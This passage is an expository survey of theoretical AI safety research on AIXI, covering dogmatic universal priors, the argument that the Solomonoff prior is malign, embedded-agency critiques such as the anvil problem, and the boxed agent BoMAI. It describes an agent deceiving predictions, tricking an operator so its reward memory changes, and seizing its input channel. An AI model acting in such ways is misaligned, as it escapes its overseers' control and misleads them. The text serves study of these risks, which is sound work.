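So whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from π, following π is its only optimal action. For example, the agent with two buttons might be in a world where the left button always gives 0.5 and the right button always gives 1. If its prior is dogmatic about pressing left, it expects about 0.5 from the left button and at most 0.0099 from trying the right one. In the earlier version of this example, the agent tried the right button once it looked three presses ahead, but with this prior, looking further ahead makes no difference.

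The agent abandons the policy only when it expects almost no future reward from following it. A supervisor who controls the agent's reward could withhold it until this expectation falls below the threshold ε, but a smaller ε makes this harder.

The paper includes a table of upper bounds on how far these machines are from an ordinary one, measured by compiler length. The middle column omits a constant.

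| Prior | Bits needed to run the biased machine on the ordinary one | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on the biased one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | *K*(*U*) + *K*(*m*) | *m* |
| Dogmatic | *K*(*U*) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

For ε = 0.01, the bottom right entry is 7 bits. Those 7 extra bits would barely affect a pure predictor, since they add only about 2.4 to the bound on its total squared error. Even for an ε of one in a million, the entry is just 20 bits. The indifference prior, by contrast, may need a million bits for an agent that lives for a million steps.

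A dogmatic agent can predict badly even when it is rewarded for predicting well. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each error, and that π gets only every third bit right. The average reward is 1/3, far above the threshold, so AIXI keeps following π, even though tossing a coin would get half the bits right. In the same way, AIXI can stay forever on a slot machine that pays out very little, or in any loop that brings some reward.

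More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy would earn in every environment. Leike later adapted the construction to candidate sets that don't contain the mixture ξ itself. In this version, every environment has its own punishing twin, which receives most of the weight.

Leike also found a prior that disables AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI. AIXItl follows a program only if it can prove that the program never overestimates the reward it will bring. The proofs use a fixed set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Leike's prior is based on a machine that gives the same outputs as an ordinary one but also searches for a contradiction in the axioms. If it found one, it would output a reward estimate that is too high. This never happens if the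 axioms are consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so AIXItl can never prove that a program meets its requirement, however much time it has, and it never approves any.

### What happens to AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. If they differ, the score can be almost anything. For example, some computable policy scores close to the lowest value any agent can get, and a different reference machine can give AIXI a dogmatic universal prior that makes it imitate that policy.

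The measure used to score agents can also be at fault. For any AIXI already running, we can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if an agent's first action matches AIXI's, and 1 forever otherwise. If the measure gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Other priors can bring a policy of doing nothing as close to the maximum score as we like.

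A second claim in AIXI's favour did not depend on the reference machine. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy π has this property. If a rival does better than π in some environment, the two policies must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. This holds even if π ignores everything it perceives.

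Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but Leike concluded in 2016 that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". In a joint paper, he and Hutter describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

These theorems prove that bad universal priors exist. They don't show that a universal prior based on an ordinary programming language would be dogmatic, and nobody would choose Leike and Hutter's machines by accident. The dogmatic agent's mistake is in its belief. Its decision is hard to fault, since if you were 99% sure that pressing a button would ruin you permanently, you would be right not to press it. But the theorems do show that universality alone doesn't prevent such beliefs from controlling an agent.

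### Attempts to repair the theory

Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine in 2010, as Leike and Hutter report. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with shorter compilers making a move more likely, and looked for the long-run proportion of time spent on each machine. These proportions would have been a neutral way to weight the machines, but Müller found that no stable set of proportions exists.

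A simpler proposal is to accept only machines that have short compilers to and from some standard machine, but the choice of standard machine is then just as arbitrary. The compiler table also suggests that the rule would exclude an elaborate dogma but might well admit "always press left", because the length of a dogmatic prior's compiler in one direction grows with *K*(π), the complexity of the policy. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* includes the question of whether the free choice of machine makes complexity itself subjective.

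Extra exploration solves this problem, because a single unpunished deviation refutes ν. Lattimore's BayesExp approaches the best achievable value on average over time for any reference machine, under suitable conditions on how it discounts future reward. Leike proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. The agent picks one candidate environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. With ε = 0.01, it would pick something other than the punishing environment about once in a hundred draws, so it would eventually test whether deviation is punished. However, an agent that has to test every threat will also eventually test one that is real.

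Leike points out that Bayesian agents learn enough to act well if a different policy supplies a history with enough exploration. Human operators could steer a dogmatic agent through the actions it expects to end badly, then hand back control. But they can't show it the results of actions they consider too dangerous to try, so the agent would keep any false beliefs about those actions.

An agent with a very short horizon, which counts only its next reward, does learn to predict sequences because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", as Leike and Hutter put it. Once it has learned the sequence, it can tell when π is about to guess wrong. Obeying π would then earn nothing, so even a slight chance of reward makes deviating better. With the two buttons, however, obeying earns 0.5 on the next press, and the short-sighted agent keeps obeying. Such an agent is also useless for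 tasks that require planning.

The remaining reply is to restrict the candidates to environments from which the agent can always recover. Leike and Hutter's example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the latest observation contains everything relevant and the agent keeps returning to earlier states whatever it does. If a Bayesian agent's horizon also grows without limit, exploration takes up a vanishing share of the time that matters to it, and the agent comes to act as well as possible. A dogmatic prior can still trap the agent in these environments if its horizon stays fixed.

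Leike shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that in one world, taking action A first leads to a reward of 1 forever and taking B leads to 0 forever, while in another world the results are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets no reward at any later step in one of these worlds. If the environment allows recovery and the discounting meets some conditions, an agent that becomes optimal in the long run loses a share of the total reward that shrinks towards zero. But AIXI's prior includes every computable trap, so an agent with this guarantee is no longer AIXI. Some later designs instead make the prior pessimistic on purpose, so that the agent is cautious where its designers want caution.

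### A dilemma for computable predictors

For pure prediction, the choice of universal Turing machine has little effect once there is enough data. Neth argues that we can't rely on this for any predictor that someone could build.

Neth shows that two common defences of Solomonoff's method conflict. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Defenders reply that this doesn't matter because all such priors converge. With probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that computers can approximate it. Neth accepts both replies for the sake of argument, but shows that two computable approximations may never converge.

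The proof relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. It takes any computable prior *p* and builds an infinite binary sequence that starts with 0. Each later digit is one to which *p* assigns a probability of at most 1/2, given the digits before it. The sequence is computable because *p* is, yet *p* assigns the entire sequence a probability of zero. For instance, if *p* treats every digit as a fair coin flip, the sequence can be all zeros. The probability of *n* zeros in a row is then 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, and however many zeros appear, *p* still assigns a probability of 1/2 to the next digit being a 1.

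Another computable prior may give the same sequence a positive probability. Two priors that differ on which sequences are impossible are not guaranteed to converge. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that at least one of them must give some probability to shared evidence driving them towards total disagreement. One could require all approximations to treat the same sequences as impossible, but this adds an assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

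In a discussion of the universal prior's safety, one commenter describes a more modest guarantee that still holds for a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any other predictor within those limits by at most an amount determined by the other predictor's complexity. This may be enough for practical work, but the guarantee covers only patterns that the limited programs can capture.

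### Hypotheses that contain agents

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different worry. He argued that the most influential programs in the universal prior may simulate worlds whose inhabitants have their own goals, and that these inhabitants could use the predictions to influence us. This worry applies even to pure prediction and doesn't depend on choosing an unusual universal Turing machine. The fullest account is Xu (2020), *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

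The argument relies on the prior penalising long programs but not slow ones. To predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate the person, or the Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Adding this extra layer of simulation can make the program shorter, even though it takes more computation. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer has to repeat every letter ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to write one instruction with repeated letters that runs ordinary Python, then write the rest normally.

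A universe with intelligent life may need only a short description. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He estimates about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads off the output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. Allowing for error, he suggests a total of 10 to 1,000 bytes. But he thinks it would take at least a million bytes to single out an important decision that someone makes with the help of the universal prior. A program that long could easily describe a universe whose inhabitants care about the decision.

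The inhabitants could work out that their world contributes to other people's predictions. They would then take control of the output, predict accurately for as long as necessary, and give a false prediction when it served them. They could also focus on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that makes the inhabitants' world look simple, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the inhabitants could give these 10⁹ to 10¹² times as much weight, which would help their hypothesis as much as making it 30 to 40 bits shorter.

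Solomonoff's bound doesn't exclude this, because it limits how many errors a forecaster makes but not when it makes them. If the shortest program that always predicts our observations correctly is a million bytes long, the bound allows about eight million wrong predictions, which could include every prediction that an important decision depends on.

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then starts to deceive must be longer than one that simply predicts well. Xu replies that the program only has to specify a world, and the deception follows from what its inhabitants want. Another objection is that civilisations with different goals would cancel each other out. But weight falls exponentially with length, so the simplest civilisation may dominate, and a hundred equally simple ones could agree to each interfere with a probability of 1%. A third objection is that the inhabitants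 might struggle to control any output that is simple to describe, since the simplest outputs start at the beginning of time, before life exists. Christiano replies that honest hypotheses face a similar penalty, because they also have to pick out one stream of data from a whole universe.

Cole Wyeth had a more basic doubt, described in Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. If good reasoning implies that we may be in a simulation, then taking the possibility seriously is not an error, and nobody has attacked anything. He came to think that the prior does introduce an error here. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a thinking being's sensors rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The hypothesis that we are not in a simulation therefore needs extra bits to explain why the data come from a camera on an inhabited planet.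 Simulators interested only in decision-makers would choose such a viewpoint anyway, so the simulation hypothesis needs fewer bits to explain it.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power. The people they hope to influence must also be able to reason about the simulators, although neither side can run the universal prior exactly. Each important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis. Moments with short descriptions are scarce, so a predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation, though this might take many years. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that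 the universal distribution "probably isn't malign" in practice.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the argument is specific to Solomonoff's prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the conclusion follows mostly from a more general argument about simulations. A review published alongside Xu's post lists three ingredients of the argument: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own inputs, and enough intelligence to reason about which civilisations might be simulating it. On this view, penalising slow programs would not remove the danger. Xu is more hopeful about such a penalty, because simulated civilisations take a long time to evolve, but he concedes that very fast ones might still overcome it.

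Leike and Hutter's results are theorems, whereas Christiano's argument is informal and its numbers are guesses. Nobody has proved whether such hypotheses dominate any particular universal prior. Christiano has made a related argument about the preferences built into neural networks, which would matter more in practice.

### What the results about priors assume

The dogmatic prior works only on an agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward, or some other quantity whose lowest possible value can serve as a threat. Comparing obeying with deviating takes only simple arithmetic, so the trap doesn't depend on unlimited computation. It also works equally well whether the agent is inside or outside its environment.

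A designer can always choose a universal prior that sets this trap, because the punishing environment is computable and the designer can choose how much weight it gets. Leike shows that other Bayesian agents can also be trapped if the environments they consider possible include some from which they can't recover.

Christiano's argument applies even to a system that only predicts and has no reward. It depends much more on the predictor being outside the world it predicts, which is why both Wyeth and the reviewer of Xu's post see this as its weakness. In its original form, the argument also requires unlimited computation, because only an unlimited predictor can run entire universes to see what their inhabitants would do. The reviewer thinks a limited but very intelligent system could reach similar conclusions by reasoning about such universes in general terms instead of simulating them.

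## The objection that a real agent is part of its world

Most of the results so far assume that AIXI's policy is outside the environment, where nothing can damage or rewrite it. From 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argued that this makes AIXI the wrong ideal for AI developers to approximate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to wonder whether the game will alter their mind. A robot in a real building, by contrast, is an embedded agent. It is made of the same material as its surroundings, which can change it, and it is much smaller than the world it has to understand.

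This objection is better treated as four separate claims, because some are much harder to answer than others. People often reduce it to a story in which AIXI destroys itself out of curiosity.

### AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable. A world that contains AIXI therefore matches none of its hypotheses exactly.

A computable version has the same problem. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a predictor that, like AIXItl, considers only programs up to a fixed length that run for at most *t* steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than *t* steps per turn, so any program that simulates a world containing the predictor must also take more than *t* steps. The predictor therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero.

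This means that realizability fails. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent's beliefs may then swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misjudge averages, hidden quantities and causes. As an example of the swinging, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and starts with equal odds. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Once there have been seven more heads than tails, the agent is 99% sure that the coin favours heads. Eventually there will have been seven more tails than heads, and the agent will be just as sure of the opposite, and its beliefs will keep swinging like this forever.

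One guarantee still holds whatever the world is like. The agent's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with starting weight *w* by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, which is 1 bit in the coin example. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that AIXI can predict about as well as any computable rival without assuming that the world is computable. But the known optimality results for its actions do assume realizability, and nobody knows how well it would act without that assumption.

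### AIXI treats its policy as beyond the world's reach

AIXI plans as if it will use the same formula to choose all its later actions. None of its hypotheses describes a world in which a fault or an engineer changes how it chooses.

Soares gives an example that Hutter's model cannot express. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. In Hutter's model, the environment receives only the agent's actions. If one machine found the answer efficiently and another overheated while finding it, both would output the same action, so the model would have to give them the same reward, even though in reality the first would get ten prizes and the second would get none.

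Letting the agent's actions rewrite its program might not be enough to answer the objection. In a LessWrong discussion, *failures of an embodied aixi*, one participant objects that AIXItl with this ability would no longer be AIXItl. Another replies that it would be AIXItl for at least one step, but would probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of self-modification. This second participant adds that the same would happen to any agent that starts out knowing so little about its environment.

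### The anvil problem

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the best-known form of the critique, which Bensinger credits largely to Yudkowsky. Suppose a close approximation of AIXI has a robot body and considers dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it. A person would expect this to end the machine's experiences, but AIXI predicts which percepts would come next. If it has noticed that grit on the camera lens spoils the picture, it might expect a clearer view after smashing the camera. It would drop the anvil if the result seemed interesting enough to observe.

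AIXI's prior includes programs that stop producing percepts, and Martin and colleagues interpret the probability this leaves missing as death. Bensinger argues that this won't help. An agent that is still running has never seen its percepts stop, so a program that predicts they will stop after the anvil falls needs an extra rule. If the rule takes 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that predicts further percepts, and nothing the agent sees before the anvil falls will change that ratio.

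### AIXI cannot model its equals

Two AIXIs in the same world could not fully understand each other, because each is uncomputable and so absent from the other's hypotheses. Two copies of AIXItl would have the same problem, because each would be too large to be among the other's hypotheses. According to Bensinger, this also deprives AIXI of an important source of evidence about danger. People see others die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them. AIXI can predict what happens to other machines but can't draw that conclusion, because it has no hypothesis in which it is one of them.

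This claim is no longer in dispute. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, list as one of the theory's shortcomings that AIXI cannot consider itself or other AIXIs as part of the environment.

### Could AIXI learn to avoid the anvil?

Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue with an imaginary defender, who replies that AIXI does not need to understand death to avoid it. People could lower its reward whenever it lifted the anvil or approached a cliff. They could also attach a magnet to one of its fuses and let it see its arm slow down. The defender argues that AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after eight such dangers it should recognise a ninth.

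Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider dangerous. If they overlooked a hazard, AIXI would expect no punishment and might ignore it. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone is near the button, and go to the edge of the cliff once it was alone. Small punishments near the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom.

These difficulties are real, but not all of them are specific to AIXI. Any learner can miss a danger that gives no warning. One commenter on the essay says that his children would have been maimed or killed without parental supervision. Bensinger agrees that a better design would still need plenty of good data, but he objects that AIXI starts with an unrealistic prior, which he thinks no amount of data would correct.

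A commenter on Bensinger's essay proposed a stronger version of the reply. Suppose a single AIXI controls machines in four cities, which share their data, and earns 1 unit of reward per step from each. When an accident destroys one machine, the view from that city goes blank, the agent can no longer act there, and its reward falls to 3. After another accident, it falls to 2. An agent that is good at finding patterns should expect a blank view and no reward once all four machines are gone. By Martin and colleagues' theorem, AIXI values permanent zero reward the same as death, so it has good reason to protect the remaining machines. The commenter accepts that AIXI might still behave irrationally in other situations, such as when it could cut the cables between the machines.

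A hypothesis does not need a special rule for death either. A program that simulated the physical world and read AIXI's percepts from a simulated wire would predict no signal from the wire after the anvil fell. Another commenter asks why Bensinger is so sure that such hypotheses are longer than their rivals. Bensinger concedes that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death.

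AIXI has more difficulty learning about damage to its own decision-making. If a magnet slows the robot's arm, AIXI can observe the effect. But if the magnet makes the computer output a different action from the one the formula would choose, the usual definition adds that action to the history as if AIXI had chosen it. AIXI learns what the action led to, but not that something interfered with its choice. A modified agent could recalculate what it would have chosen at each earlier step and compare the result with what it saw its arm do. It could then learn that magnets near the computer cause mismatches, and infer that an anvil might cause a permanent one. Engineers would have to expose it to harmless interference before giving it the power to destroy itself.

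With this kind of guidance, AIXI might well avoid the anvil, so the story is weak as a prediction. Self-improvement is a more lasting problem. Bensinger argues that AIXItl can't understand that better hardware would improve its future choices, so it would pursue only the upgrades that people rewarded. He concludes that agents of this type would not improve themselves rapidly without help. If he is right, AIXI is also a poor model of a dangerous self-improving machine.

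### Why it is hard to put the agent inside

MIRI's researchers had no replacement ready. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls the missing theory naturalized induction. It would have to specify which environments contain a given agent, how to measure simplicity among them and how to score the agent's performance. Bensinger suggests that each hypothesis should combine a description of a world with a "bridge" rule that says which physical events in it correspond to the agent's experiences. He admits that the proposal is informal and might have worse flaws than AIXI.

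Because AIXI is separate from its environment, it can also compare its options by running each candidate environment on any sequence of actions and seeing what results. An embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, which the agent may be able to predict. Demski and Garrabrant show why this is a problem using an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has a probability of zero, and calculating the expected value of taking the $10 in the usual way means dividing by zero.

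An agent that relies on logical proof can do even worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of the statement *S*, "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5:

1. Suppose a proof of *S* exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
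3. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, an if-statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of *S* is true as well.
4. A proof of *S* would therefore make *S* true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that *S* itself must then be provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Like an agent with a dogmatic prior, this agent never tries the option it has misjudged. Making it less certain of what it will choose doesn't necessarily help. If it can imagine taking the other option only after a cosmic ray hits its circuits, it will judge that option by what a damaged machine would do next.

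### An agent made of bits in the world

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made the first thorough attempt at a formal repair in their 2012 paper "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence". As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the paper places the agent inside the environment's computation to various degrees. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world can read or overwrite these bits like any others, so it can change the agent's policy.

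Orseau and Ring's definition of intelligence does not explain how an agent that is part of its world should reason. Demski and Garrabrant object that it takes the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the world who chooses which agent to put into it. Soares adds that the designer must already have a probability distribution describing its beliefs about the world, which is much of what a theory of learning should supply. Wyeth and Hutter think the extreme version of the definition captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

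### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way for ideal agents to reason about equally powerful agents. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by simulating them, neither ever finishes, because each simulation must contain a simulation of the player running it, which must contain another simulation, and so on.

An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Ordinary oracles answer questions about machines weaker than themselves, while a reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that consult it. Such a machine could consult the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering "yes"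 or "no" at random with equal chances, so the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Soares used this device to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include machines with access to the same oracle. The agent is itself such a machine, so realizability can hold even in a world that contains it and others like it. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives some initial probability to what the others will actually do.

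Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version excellent and perhaps underappreciated. At least one reflective oracle has an algorithm whose successive guesses settle on the right answers, so a randomised program could approximate the agent more closely the longer it ran. Nobody has proved this for AIXI without allowing a margin of error. But the reflective agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. It also cannot handle Soares's overheating example, because a long calculation has no downside for this agent.

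### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. This agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it predicts its own future actions instead of searching every possible plan as AIXI does. At each step, it estimates how much reward each available action would lead to if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

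Wyeth and Hutter point out two limits. First, the agent's possible policies must include an optimal one, which is a realizability assumption about the agent itself. Reflective oracles can satisfy it. Second, Self-AIXI starts with independent beliefs about its policy and its environment. The weight of each combination is the product

$$w(\pi,\nu)=2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$$

for policy π and environment ν. Evidence about how the world works therefore cannot show the agent that an anvil would change its policy, because no combination connects the two.

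### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

A more direct approach applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and observations, so that the same programs model both. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, which was one reason for developing the reflective version. Wyeth and Hutter were apparently the first to analyse it in detail, in 2025, under the name joint AIXI.

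Its beliefs differ from AIXI's in one important way. With *h* for the history, *a* for the next action and ν*ᵢ* for a hypothesis that starts with weight *wᵢ*, the new weight is

$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h\,a)}$$

In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well. Here, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, so the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

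This can have odd effects. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally likely hypotheses. In a generous world, it presses the left button 90% of the time and always gets a reward of 1. In a mean world, it presses left 10% of the time and always gets 0. The button has no effect on the reward in either world. But the agent would consider the generous world 90% likely after pressing left and 10% likely after pressing right, so it presses left. Its reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

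Wyeth and Hutter test whether joint AIXI can learn the simplest environment they could think of. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment copies it back as the reward:

$$e_t=a_t$$

Ordinary AIXI has no difficulty with this environment. If the shortest program for it were 10 bits long, AIXI would give the whole sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1024, however long the run lasted. The probability could stay that high only if AIXI's predictions soon became nearly perfect.

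For joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which the product of the probabilities of the correct percepts falls to zero. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a string of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The rule is obvious to a person, but Solomonoff's prior can keep giving the repeated bit a probability clearly below 1. If that probability were 90% on a hundred occasions, the product would already be below 0.003%.

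The rest of the probability goes to the possibility that there will be no next percept. Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment if, at each step, it rescales the probabilities of the possible next percepts to sum to one. Suppose it gives the correct percept 0.89 and the wrong one 0.01, leaving 0.10 for no next percept. After rescaling, the correct percept has 0.89/0.90, or about 99%. Since this rescaled probability must approach 100%, the wrong percept's original probability must approach zero, and any lasting shortfall must be the probability of no next percept.

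However, rescaling removes the missing probability, which is the only thing in the prior that might represent death. Wyeth and Hutter also think the result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, though this is an open problem.

The negative result is limited too, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. No program can compute the bad sequence, so it must contain infinitely many zeros. If it were all ones after some point, it would be computable. In the copying environment, an agent following this sequence would pass up reward infinitely often. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would do this, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee of learning but doesn't prove that the agent would fail.

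### Agents that predict themselves and one another

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, combine several of these ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of many agents that learn about one another. Their agents consider "universes" instead of environments. Each universe describes the agent together with everything around it, including how other agents learn. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and unlike Self-AIXI, it can believe that the two are connected. Its hypotheses include all computable universes, with more weight on simpler ones. Reflective oracles extend these hypotheses to universes that contain agents of the same kind, which gives each agent its grain of truth.

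The prior makes these agents expect to meet others like themselves. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits and a short instruction to use the description twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents.

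This matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, so standard game theory recommends it. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's choice makes a different calculation:

| Probability that the other player makes the same choice | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
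|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes the better choice once the probability exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Two exact copies that recognise each other will therefore cooperate.

The main theorem is that agents with a grain of truth end up playing what Meulemans and colleagues call an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy comes within a small margin ε of the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. The equilibrium is "subjective" because an agent may still be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation or rule out an agent being trapped by a dogmatic prior.

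Genewein and colleagues say this theory addresses AIXI's inability to model itself or equally powerful agents. It can also represent a universe in which a falling anvil changes what the agent does. But it relies on evidential reasoning, which many philosophers reject because it can favour an action that causes nothing good, as in the example with the generous and mean worlds. The theory also assumes unlimited computation, whereas real agents are smaller than their world and do not know everything that follows from their beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the laws of physics and the starting state of its universe, yet can work out only roughly what will happen. Ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty. Logical induction, developed at MIRI by Garrabrant and others, is an early attempt to cover it.

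### What the critique refutes

The critique mainly challenges the assumption that the agent is outside its environment, and it succeeds against AIXI as a design. Closer approximations of the formula would reproduce this assumption more faithfully. Training might prevent the worst accidents, but the agent would still have no hypothesis in which the world changes how the agent chooses.

The universal prior needs a larger set of hypotheses, and reflective oracles show that at least one larger set is consistent. Unlimited computation has proved much harder to give up. The reflective version of AIXI and the theory of Meulemans and colleagues both rely on it to fix AIXI's separation of agent and world. MIRI's researchers object that AIXI reasons well only because it is larger than its world, which no real agent can be. They don't object to uncomputable models as such, and Demski and Garrabrant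 want a theory of embedded agents as clear as AIXI, even if no computer could run it.

The critique barely challenges the assumption of explicit reward maximisation, and even relies on it. Soares, like Ring and Orseau, expects a capable reward maximiser to take control of its input channel, and being part of the world would not remove its incentive to do so.

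## Safer agents built from the same theory

Since 2019, Michael Cohen, Hutter and several co-authors have changed parts of AIXI's definition to make agents they could prove safe in some respect. An agent that tests everything for itself will eventually test something fatal, so each of their designs leaves risky exploration to a mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy that chooses some of the actions. The designs differ in how they restrain the agent when the mentor isn't choosing.

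### A reward maximiser in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which Cohen designed with Badri Vellambi and Hutter. It works in episodes:

1. An operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer and starts an episode, which locks the door.
2. At each step the agent prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
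3. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, or as soon as the operator presses the button that opens the door. If the operator leaves early, every remaining step gives a reward of 0.

The agent plans only for the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. Gaining power outside the room therefore wouldn't increase the reward the agent plans for.

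A second person, the mentor, sometimes takes over for a whole episode. This is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it about the world and the mentor's policy. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it calls the mentor tends to zero. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both theorems require realizability, meaning that the true environment and the mentor's policy must be among the candidates the agent considers.

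The sealed room works only if the agent also believes that outside events can't affect its reward. The reward ends up as a number in the computer's memory, so the agent faces a version of the distal and proximal hypotheses: its reward may be whatever the operator typed, or whatever the memory cell holds. Under the proximal hypothesis, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that eventually changes the cell.

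The proposed solution is a prior that penalises memory. A world-model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during one, and each extra cell multiplies its starting weight by a constant below 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must track those events during the episode, whereas a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens can work out what happened outside afterwards. If tracking outside events takes 20 more cells and each cell halves the weight, the dangerous model has about a millionth of the other's weight for as long as both predict equally well. With a severe enough penalty, the agent will almost certainly eventually plan only with models in which outside events don't affect the current episode's rewards.

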